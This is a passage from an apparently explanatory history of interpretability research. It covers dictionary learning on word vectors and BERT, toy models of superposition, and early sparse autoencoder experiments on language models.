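| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The atoms clearly capture the clothing sense of "tie", and two of them cover the sporting sense. None is clearly about fastening, unless the one for wires and cables counts. The opera atom is an error, and Arora and colleagues note that the last atom or two are often wrong.

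They then checked whether the atoms could identify a word's senses. For each of 200 ambiguous words, the algorithm had to pick the true senses from a list of 20 that included senses of other words. When it picked four, it found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its picks were correct. Graduate students who weren't native English speakers did about as well. The algorithm also compared each candidate sense with the original word vector, so the result wasn't due to the atoms alone. Two thousand atoms were too coarse to separate all the senses in WordNet.

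In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) learned 1,000 directions, which they called word factors, and expressed word vectors as sums of these factors with nonnegative coefficients. The vector for "apple" split into technology, fruit, dessert and organism factors. The vector for "king" had a bedding factor when trained on a crawl of the web, where the word often refers to a bed size, but not when trained on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues named each factor by reading the words with the highest coefficients, without an intrusion test, and could not identify a meaning for just under 10% of the factors.

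They also edited word vectors by adding factors to them. The average word vector had a length of 7.2 and each factor a length of 1. Adding four times the "female" factor to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and adding four times the "vehicle" factor to "hospital" gave "ambulance". Requiring answers to analogy questions to have a high enough value on the relevant group of factors raised GloVe's accuracy from 72.7% to 78.0%, though this uses knowledge of which relation each question is about.

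### One dictionary for all of BERT

A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, but a transformer computes a new activation for each occurrence. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed that these activations are also sparse sums of elementary parts, which they called transformer factors. Bruno Olshausen, who had worked on the 1996 model of vision, co-authored both this paper and the one on word factors.

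The proposal was an analogy with word vectors. The theory of word senses doesn't support it, because the sum in that theory comes from averaging over many occurrences of a word, while an activation comes from a single occurrence. Arora and colleagues had called their weighted sums "linear superposition", but they gave no general reason why a network's features would overlap.

Yun and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer language model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. They learned a single dictionary for all the layers because they expected a factor that appears in an early layer to stay in the residual stream. They alternated the same two steps as the 1996 method, with an L1 penalty and nonnegative coefficients, but gave rare words extra weight so that words like "the" would not dominate. Training on 200,000 batches of 200 activations took about two days on one graphics card,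 with up to 1,000 steps of a fast form of iterative thresholding per batch.

To see where a factor emerges, they averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer. Factors that peaked early usually picked out one sense of one word. Factor 30, for example, came to represent "left" as a verb. At the input, its highest coefficients were on several senses of "left", but by layer 2 most were on the verb, and by layer 4 all were.

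They checked this on a corpus with hand-labelled parts of speech. A simple classifier that used only the layer-4 coefficient of factor 30 identified "left" as a verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label the part of speech of every word scored 96.3%, but the simple classifier had an easier task because it dealt only with "left".

Factors that peaked after layer 6 mostly responded to patterns in phrases or sentences. Factor 13 responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples at layers 4 and 6 fit this pattern, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Other factors responded to patterns across longer stretches of text, including repeated phrases and the opening of a biography. To find out which words such a factor depends on, Yun and colleagues masked tokens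 at random and fitted a linear model to the change in the factor's coefficient.

They also tested their labels by rewriting sentences. Factor 35, which they had labelled "consecutive adjectives", had a coefficient of 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

| Change to the sentence | Coefficient of factor 35 |
|---|---|
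| None | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| Neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

The factor clearly responds to the pattern, but neutral adjectives lower the coefficient by a third even though they fit the label just as well as positive ones. This suggests that the factor also responds to the language of reviews. Another label, "past tense", looks too broad, since nearly all the examples listed for that factor are about songs, films, books or games that someone ranked, reviewed or released.

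All these checks change the text and observe the factor. None changes a factor inside BERT to see whether the model's predictions change, so they can't show that BERT uses the factors. Zhang and colleagues had edited word vectors directly, but checked only which word was nearest to the result.

By 2021, most parts of the later method existed, but in separate works. SPINE trained an encoder on fixed word vectors, while Yun and colleagues used a transformer's activations without an encoder. The dictionaries for word vectors had at most a few thousand directions, far fewer than the largest ones of 2023. In their 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues edited activations and measured the effect on predictions. They describe their approach as similar to that of Yun and colleagues but say they built on the work of Sharkey and colleagues.

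## The superposition hypothesis and its toy models, 2020 to 2022

The superposition hypothesis came from studying neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in one of its middle layers that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally clean car detector. Instead, the car neuron feeds into several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so those neurons respond to both dogs and cars.

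The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing them saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a picture, so later layers can usually work out which one is present. Other researchers had also reported vision neurons that respond to unrelated things, and the Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites such reports from 2016 and 2020.

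These observations didn't show that training would produce overlapping features in general. This is hard to test on a real network because nobody has a list of its true features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by inventing the features and training small networks to store them.

### A network with known features

Each input to the toy model is a list x of feature values. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I, which sets how much an error in that feature adds to the loss. This setup reflects three assumptions about real features: most are rare, they outnumber the network's dimensions, and some are more useful than others.

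The network compresses x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h plays the part of the activation, and column Wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. To estimate feature i, the readout takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Training minimises

loss = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model, which is identical except that it lacks the ReLU.

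With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

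The researchers then tried 20 features in 5 dimensions, each feature having 0.7 times the importance of the one before. The linear model always stored only the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all features shared dimensions. A model with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

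### Why the ReLU makes sharing possible

Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The readout should give 1 for feature i and 0 for the others. Adding up the errors over all choices of i gives

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The left sum falls when the network represents more features. The right sum is the penalty for interference, the false signal in feature j when feature i is active. A similar formula for the linear model contains (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² without the ReLU, so overlaps of either sign increase the loss, and storing more features than dimensions never helps.

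With a ReLU, a negative overlap between feature directions causes no error as long as only one feature is active. Two opposite directions of length 1 have a dot product of −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Two dimensions have room for two such pairs, so four features fit without false signals, but five do not. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a dot product of −0.81 with two of the others, which is harmless, and 0.31 with its two neighbours. A negative bias can remove this positive interference, but it also weakens the true signal, so the network lengthens its feature directions to compensate.

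This filtering is much less reliable when several features are active at once. With five features, two or more are active on 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but only 8% at 90% sparsity.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. The network can either represent both features in opposite directions or represent only one feature.

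With W = (1, −1) and no bias, the two features are represented in opposite directions. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, the output for the larger is the difference between them, and the output for the smaller is zero. Each output is too low by the smaller value, so the total squared error is twice the square of that value.

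The smaller of two independent values, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, exceeds t with probability (1 − t)². Its density is therefore 2(1 − t), and its average square is

∫₀¹ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

The expected error is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The loss is p²/3.

The model keeps only the first feature when W = (1, 0) and b = (0, p/2). The first output is then exact, and the second always equals the second feature's mean, which is the best constant guess. The second feature has an average square of p × 1/3 and a mean of p/2, so the loss is its variance, p/3 − p²/4.

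Sharing has the lower loss if

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7, which is about 0.57.

| Probability active, p | Loss when sharing | Loss when keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Sharing a dimension causes an error only when both features are active, so the loss from sharing falls with the square of p, while the loss from dropping a feature falls roughly in proportion to p. No linear model can do better than the right-hand column, because the features have equal variance and one dimension can carry only half of the total variance. Shi and colleagues describe the same contrast for features in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, while a linear readout misses at least half of each.

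The figure of 4/7 comes from comparing two fixed settings of the weights. A trained network can do a little better, for example by adding a small positive bias to the shared solution, which partly corrects the larger value when both features are active. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases and found another solution when both features are dense and important. In this solution, both weights are close to 1/√2, so each output is roughly the average of the two features. With weights of exactly 1/√2, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature with the help of a bias.

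### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the probability that each feature is active from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten models for each combination and recorded whether the second feature was missing, had the dimension to itself, or shared it. The three outcomes formed distinct regions on a grid, with mostly sharp boundaries, and the researchers compared these regions to the phases of a material.

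The calculation above gives an approximate boundary. If the second feature has importance I, sharing has a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second feature has a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). For I no greater than 1, sharing wins when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

When the features are equally important, the limit is again 4/7. When the second is a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 0.16, because sharing also adds errors to the more important feature. When I is greater than 1, the features swap roles.

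A sharp boundary appears where the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues found similar boundaries with three features in two dimensions. McGrath's solution shows that some transitions are gradual, which explains a blurry area where the three regions meet. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reproduced the diagrams but found that they look quite different with other activation functions. The exact boundaries are therefore weak evidence about any particular language model.

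### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, they settle into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others gets a share of 1. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so each feature gets 0.4 of a dimension. The shares in the trained models clustered at a few such fractions.

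| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Many of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. A model with 30 dimensions can combine many small shapes at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes don't interfere.

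Elhage and colleagues called some of this structure "too elegant to be true" and thought it might be partly specific to the toy model. When they made one feature in a pentagon rarer than the rest, the others moved towards it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposite features, and the rare feature was no longer represented. Real features presumably differ a lot in frequency and importance, so regular shapes seem unlikely.

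The experiments with correlated features probably matter more for later work. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there wasn't enough room, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. When correlated features were less sparse, the network often merged a pair into a single direction representing their sum. A dictionary trained on such activations couldn't recover the two features separately, because the network represented only their sum.

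### Neurons and computation

The coordinates of h in the basic toy model have no special meaning, just like those of the residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to h as well. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were active at least half the time. With sparser features, some neurons stayed monosemantic while others became polysemantic. When features were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. The researchers trained 1,000 models at each sparsity and displayed the one with the lowest loss, so a typical run may show a less regular pattern.

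That network only had to copy its input. A harder test was to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network that doesn't share neurons needs two per feature, and 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Elhage and colleagues gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

With features active 30% of the time, every neuron was still monosemantic. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled the less important features, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The network was therefore doing useful computation with shared neurons. The researchers couldn't measure how much sharing helped by comparing losses across sparsity levels, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

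"Toy Models of Superposition" explains how some of the shared neurons operate in a model that computes absolute values. One neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and feeds into the outputs for |x₁| and |x₂| with weights of ½ and 2. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the neuron's value is ½, so it correctly adds 1 to |x₂| and adds an error of only ¼ to |x₁|. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, its value is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to |x₁| but adds an error of 4 to |x₂|. A second neuron, active when x₁ is positive, makes this error negative by pushing the output for |x₂| far below zero, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero.

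### What the paper claimed about real networks

"Toy Models of Superposition" claimed to show that superposition occurs in trained networks under fairly natural conditions. It also proposed that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far the results would generalise. They expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, and were much less sure about the geometry and the behaviour during training.

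The main evidence for the superposition hypothesis was that its toy models matched existing observations of real networks. Like the toy models, real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layers as neurons that respond to a single feature. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in later layers, where features are more specific and so probably rarer. This agreement is some evidence for the hypothesis, but researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons and had designed the toy models to explain them. A successful prediction of something nobody had yet observed would have been stronger evidence.

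The assumption that features are directions passed one test of this kind. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and could read the state of the board from its activations, but only with a nonlinear classifier, which seemed to count against linear features. Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using different features. Neel Nanda then found that a linear classifier works if it classifies pieces as "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white. When he edited activations along these directions, the model played legal moves for the edited board. Elhage and colleagues report in the comments added to their paper that Nanda regarded this as a case where the assumption could have failed. The result supports linear features, but doesn't show that they are in superposition.

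Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the idea wasn't new. They traced superposition in neural networks to the 2016 work of Arora and colleagues on word senses, and noted its close relation to compressed sensing and to theories of how the brain encodes information. Their contribution was to demonstrate it in networks whose true features are known and to explain when it occurs. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere independently reproduced the basic results.

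### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The toy models show that superposition can cause polysemantic neurons, but so can perpendicular feature directions that are rotated away from the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features without an overcomplete dictionary. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this possibility.

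Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer found that the training procedure also matters. They changed how they initialised and trained some toy models, and the neurons came out monosemantic. In some limiting cases, this didn't seem to make the models any worse. Polysemantic neurons can therefore arise even when the network has no need for them. (The cause that Bricken and colleagues later found, in the way prediction loss is calculated, is different again.)

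For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. The directions must overlap, and a specified type of readout must still recover each feature to within a stated error. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because it requires knowing the features.

### How many features can a layer hold?

A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can't necessarily use exponentially many features, because each active feature produces small false signals along the others' directions, and these add up when several features are active.

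With m features, each active with probability p, about pm are active at once, so adding features also adds interference. Elhage and colleagues used a result from compressed sensing to show that accurate recovery needs n to be at least a constant times

m p ln(1/p)

For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the constant were 1, a layer could hold about 22 features per dimension when each is active 1% of the time and about 145 when each is active 0.1% of the time. The result assumes that the readout is accurate on every input and that W nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

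Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that one can also read each feature by taking a dot product with a fixed vector, called a probe. They asked how many dimensions are necessary if the probes must work to within a fixed error for every combination of k active features. Their answer is that about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least a constant times

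(k² / log k) log(m/k)

are necessary, compared with roughly k log(m/k) for compressed sensing. For a million features with 20 active, and ignoring constants, k² ln m is about 5,500 and k ln(m/k) about 220.

The square comes from how interference adds up. With k features active, the total error stays below ε if each pair interferes by less than ε/k. Among m random directions in n dimensions, the largest overlap is roughly √(log m / n). Setting this equal to ε/k and solving for n gives k² log m / ε². To show that other arrangements can't do much better, Garg and colleagues start from a theorem that any large group of features in too few dimensions must include a pair with substantial interference. Applying this to every large group gives many such pairs, so some feature must have interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those push in the same direction, and if all k are active at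 once, the error exceeds ε.

To separate features, each probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. For example, if "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) separate them exactly. This is one reason for a sparse autoencoder to use different weights for encoding and decoding.

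Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to the probes doesn't help much when features are either present or absent. The ReLU can still be decisive in the toy model because training there minimises average loss, while the theorem requires the readout to work for every combination of k features. The readout fails for two features with opposite directions whenever both are active, but this adds little to the average loss if they are almost never active together.

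*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies the average loss directly. Its model is close to the toy model, but it has no bias, and all features are equally important and can be positive or negative. The readout raises each value to an odd power r instead of applying ReLU. Cubing, for example, leaves 1 unchanged but shrinks a false signal of 0.1 to 0.001.

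They measured how much the network reduces the loss compared with always guessing zero. Without superposition, the reduction is at most of order pn, and a linear readout does no better. With superposition and more than nʳ features, the reduction is of order pnʳ when p is below about 1/nʳ. For cubing and ten dimensions, this is about a hundredfold improvement, ignoring constants, but only if each feature is active less than once in a thousand inputs. For denser features, the upper and lower bounds don't match, so the best possible loss is unknown. For many distributions of feature values, the reduction cannot exceed a constant times n, so superposition can help only by a constant factor when most features are active. These bounds confirm the main pattern of the 2022 experiments for a slightly different network, but they don't explain the pentagons or the exact boundaries in the phase diagram.

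### Three ways to deal with superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features and described three strategies for getting one. With such a list, researchers might be able to rule out certain kinds of harmful behaviour, instead of only failing to find them.

- Train models without superposition. In the toy models, an L1 penalty on h is enough, at the cost of a higher loss. The cost for a language model could be large, because many of its features are extremely rare. One possible way to reduce it is a mixture of experts, a design that runs only some blocks of neurons on each input, so that extra neurons need less computation.
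- Train the model as usual, then find an overcomplete set of directions that describes its features. This leaves the model's performance untouched and is a standard sparse coding problem.
- Combine the two, by changing the model so that it has less superposition and its features are easier to find afterwards. A small reduction should cost almost nothing, because training has already brought the model to a point where slightly more or less superposition barely changes the loss.

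Sparse autoencoders follow the second strategy, which Elhage and colleagues expected to be difficult. Nobody knows how many features to look for. The directions also don't correspond to parts of the network such as neurons, so tracing how the network computes with them takes further work. For a large language model, the data might be the activations of millions of neurons on billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand or more times as many directions as neurons.

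## From synthetic data to language models, late 2022 to mid-2023

In 2022, the most attractive way to deal with superposition was to avoid it, because if each neuron represented one feature, researchers could interpret neurons directly, without a dictionary. Anthropic tried this first, and turned to dictionary learning partly because its attempts fell short.

### Networks without superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that MLP neurons apply. Transformers often use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. The replacement makes the neurons in a layer compete:

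SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting much larger shares. Multiplying each number by its share turns the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long. This operation therefore shrinks a feature spread over several neurons much more than a feature that lies along one neuron.

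On its own, this change made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as standard ones 30 to 50% smaller. When the SoLU was followed by a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, the models performed like standard ones within 5% of their own size, up to 50 billion parameters.

To measure interpretability, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They didn't know which model the neuron came from, and they marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% with 64 layers. That smaller increase is a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be due to chance.

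The LayerNorm also undermines the result. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again before the next layer reads it, so the model can still use superposition in activations too small for an observer to notice. In an informal, unblinded check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after the LayerNorm than before it.

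Elhage and colleagues saw the loss of performance, and its recovery once superposition was possible again, as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis. But they had originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations, and that correction might explain some of the recovery. They later lost confidence in the interpretability test, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to others when weakly active.

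Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, changed the training instead of the architecture. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 sparse features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 dimensions, and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. They called a neuron monosemantic if its response to a single feature made up more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all features.

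Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. These neurons had negative biases, so the researchers started every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active and the network could not learn, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. Networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested.

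This worked in networks with more neurons than features, whereas superposition is supposed to let a network represent more features than it has neurons. The network had 16 neurons per input dimension, compared with the usual four in a transformer. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation the extra neurons required by making the network sparse, the loss rose substantially. Even the most monosemantic networks still had roughly 64 highly polysemantic neurons.

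Bricken and colleagues later took sparsity to its limit, training language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The reason is the same as in the earlier example of a single neuron and four situations, where the prediction loss is lower if the neuron responds to two situations instead of one. If we score the same predictions by squared error, both arrangements have a loss of exactly ½. This may be why the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, which were trained on squared error, could become monosemantic without a higher loss.

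A sparse autoencoder also trains on squared error, so this argument against sparse language models doesn't apply to it. Training one also leaves the language model unchanged, so the model's performance doesn't drop.

Anthropic tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues chose it because it can train on billions of activations and because the classic methods might be "too strong", recovering features that the language model itself cannot access. The encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as able to separate features as the model is. This argument is plausible, but it rests on the resemblance and not on a comparison of which features the two can recover.

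### The interim report of December 2022

The first test of this approach after the toy models was *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They wanted to know whether an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations would find the directions that had produced them. They weren't sure it would, since a wrong dictionary might reconstruct the data equally well.

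They started with 512 random directions of length 1 in 256 dimensions, one for each feature. To decide which features were active, they drew 512 correlated numbers from a normal distribution and replaced each with the fraction of the distribution below it. They multiplied these values by a factor that fell exponentially from one feature to the next, which made some features more common than others. They then rescaled the results so that about five features would be active on average, and used them as the features' probabilities of being active. Each active feature got a random strength between 0 and 1, and the synthetic activation was the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength.

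The autoencoder was the basic one, with separate weights for encoding and decoding, dictionary directions of length 1 and no constant in the decoder. To compare its dictionary with the true directions, the researchers used the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (gᵢ · dⱼ)

Here g₁ to gₘ are the true directions and the dⱼ are the learned ones. The score is the average similarity between each true direction and the learned direction most similar to it. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the autoencoder has learned the first but merged the other two into (−1, 0). The highest similarities are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so the score is 0.73. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19.

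The measure doesn't count learned directions that aren't the best match for anything, so a dictionary can score well even if it contains duplicate or meaningless directions.

With 512 latents, the autoencoder recovered the true directions well when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a smaller coefficient, it could reconstruct the data accurately and still learn the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error alone does not show that a dictionary is right. Recovery was also nearly complete with one to eight times as many latents as features, although the score fell slowly as the dictionary grew.

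Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger L1 coefficients, probably at least partly because the researchers' penalty used the average of the latents instead of their sum. If five latents each have a value of 0.5 and the rest are zero, their sum is 2.5 in any dictionary, but the average is eight times smaller with 4,096 latents than with 512. The same coefficient therefore penalises the larger dictionary much less. A reader suspected this from the plots, and Sharkey later called using the average "pretty silly".

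### Choosing the settings without knowing the truth

Nobody can calculate the similarity to the true directions in a real network, so the Conjecture team looked for other signs of a good dictionary size and L1 coefficient. They found that dead latents almost never appeared when there were no more latents than true features, but became common when the dictionary or the coefficient was too large. They also found a range of coefficients where the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty both stayed nearly constant, and recovery was good in this range.

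Their other idea was to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Two dictionaries that agree have probably both found the true features, because there is only one right set of directions and there are many ways to learn wrong ones. In their results, however, agreement seems to have been highest for a dictionary with half the true number of latents. A small dictionary may learn only the most common features, which a larger one also finds, so agreement doesn't show that a dictionary is complete.

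They then trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer with about 31 million parameters.

| Sign | Synthetic data | Transformer, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Common once the dictionary or coefficient is too large | None, even in the largest dictionaries |
| Loss as the coefficient rises | Nearly constant over a range with good recovery | No clear best setting |
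| Agreement between dictionaries | High near good settings | Low throughout |

These results were inconclusive. If the dictionaries had no dead latents because they were still too small, the layer had more than 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers called this very weak evidence, and Sharkey later regretted publishing a figure because many readers took it too seriously.

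The synthetic data also differed from real activations in ways that could have made recovery easier. It had only two features per dimension and no noise, and its random directions could have negative entries, whereas MLP activations are usually positive. One reader suggested training a toy model to create its own superposition and then decoding it. Sharkey replied that random directions in 256 dimensions would be about as far apart as the toy model's and were easier to produce.

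The Conjecture team thought that a dictionary for a large model might cost more to train than the model itself. Although their report helped establish sparse autoencoders, they wrote that building models without superposition was looking increasingly attractive.

### Replications and a smaller transformer

Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai reproduced the results on synthetic data, as did Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith, who published their code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Anthropic researchers had already been training similar autoencoders, although on synthetic features that were uncorrelated and equally common.

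Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again with a much smaller transformer in *Minor sparse coding update*, slides posted in April 2023. The model had a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons per MLP layer. They also made the synthetic data harder, with eight features per dimension. The plots for the two kinds of data now looked much more alike, and suggested that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. The researchers suspected that they had trained the earlier autoencoders far too little. But they had changed both the model and the synthetic data, so the improvement may have had other causes.

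They also looked at the passages that activated individual latents most strongly. One latent responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to Greek letters. They estimated from a sample that about 600 latents would be easy to label. But they marked six of the 31 latents in the random sample on their slides as polysemantic or possibly so, and several others had labels such as "The word 'parking' and token 'Im'".

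### Evidence from real neurons

Separate work tested for superposition in language models without learning a dictionary. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose more than 100 properties of text in advance, such as its language or the presence of a particular compound word. For seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they then trained classifiers, called sparse probes, to detect each property from the activations of at most k neurons. A single neuron carries the property if k = 1 is enough, while the information is spread over several neurons if accuracy rises as k grows.

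"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reported that combinations of polysemantic neurons in early layers represented compound words such as "social security", as superposition theory predicts. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, so it was a poor detector on its own. A combination can detect the target phrase better because its neurons all respond to that phrase but differ in the others they respond to.

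Middle layers had neurons that seemed to represent one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. Detecting a property took fewer neurons on average in larger models, but the effect of size varied. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, some split into more specific properties, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the weights to argue that the first quarter of the MLP layers contains much more superposition than the rest. In toy models, superposition is associated with large weights and negative biases, and the neurons in these early layers had both. But Jermyn and colleagues had found negative biases on monosemantic neurons, so negative biases alone are ambiguous evidence of superposition.

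The study did not establish that any neuron is strictly monosemantic, which would require checking its behaviour on every kind of text. It also did not count the features in a layer or show that they outnumber the neurons. Probing can find only the features a researcher chooses to look for, and the labels may be wrong. For example, a neuron that separates politicians' names from other names might respond to politics in general. The compound-word neurons are still better evidence for superposition than the mere existence of polysemantic neurons, because they show how a model can represent a specific phrase with neurons that are individually ambiguous.

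### The method reaches Pythia

By mid-2023, Cunningham, Riggs Smith and Aidan Ewart were applying sparse autoencoders to the smallest Pythia model. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs Smith (2023) studied an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons. He trained two dictionaries separately and focused on latents that had nearly the same direction in both.

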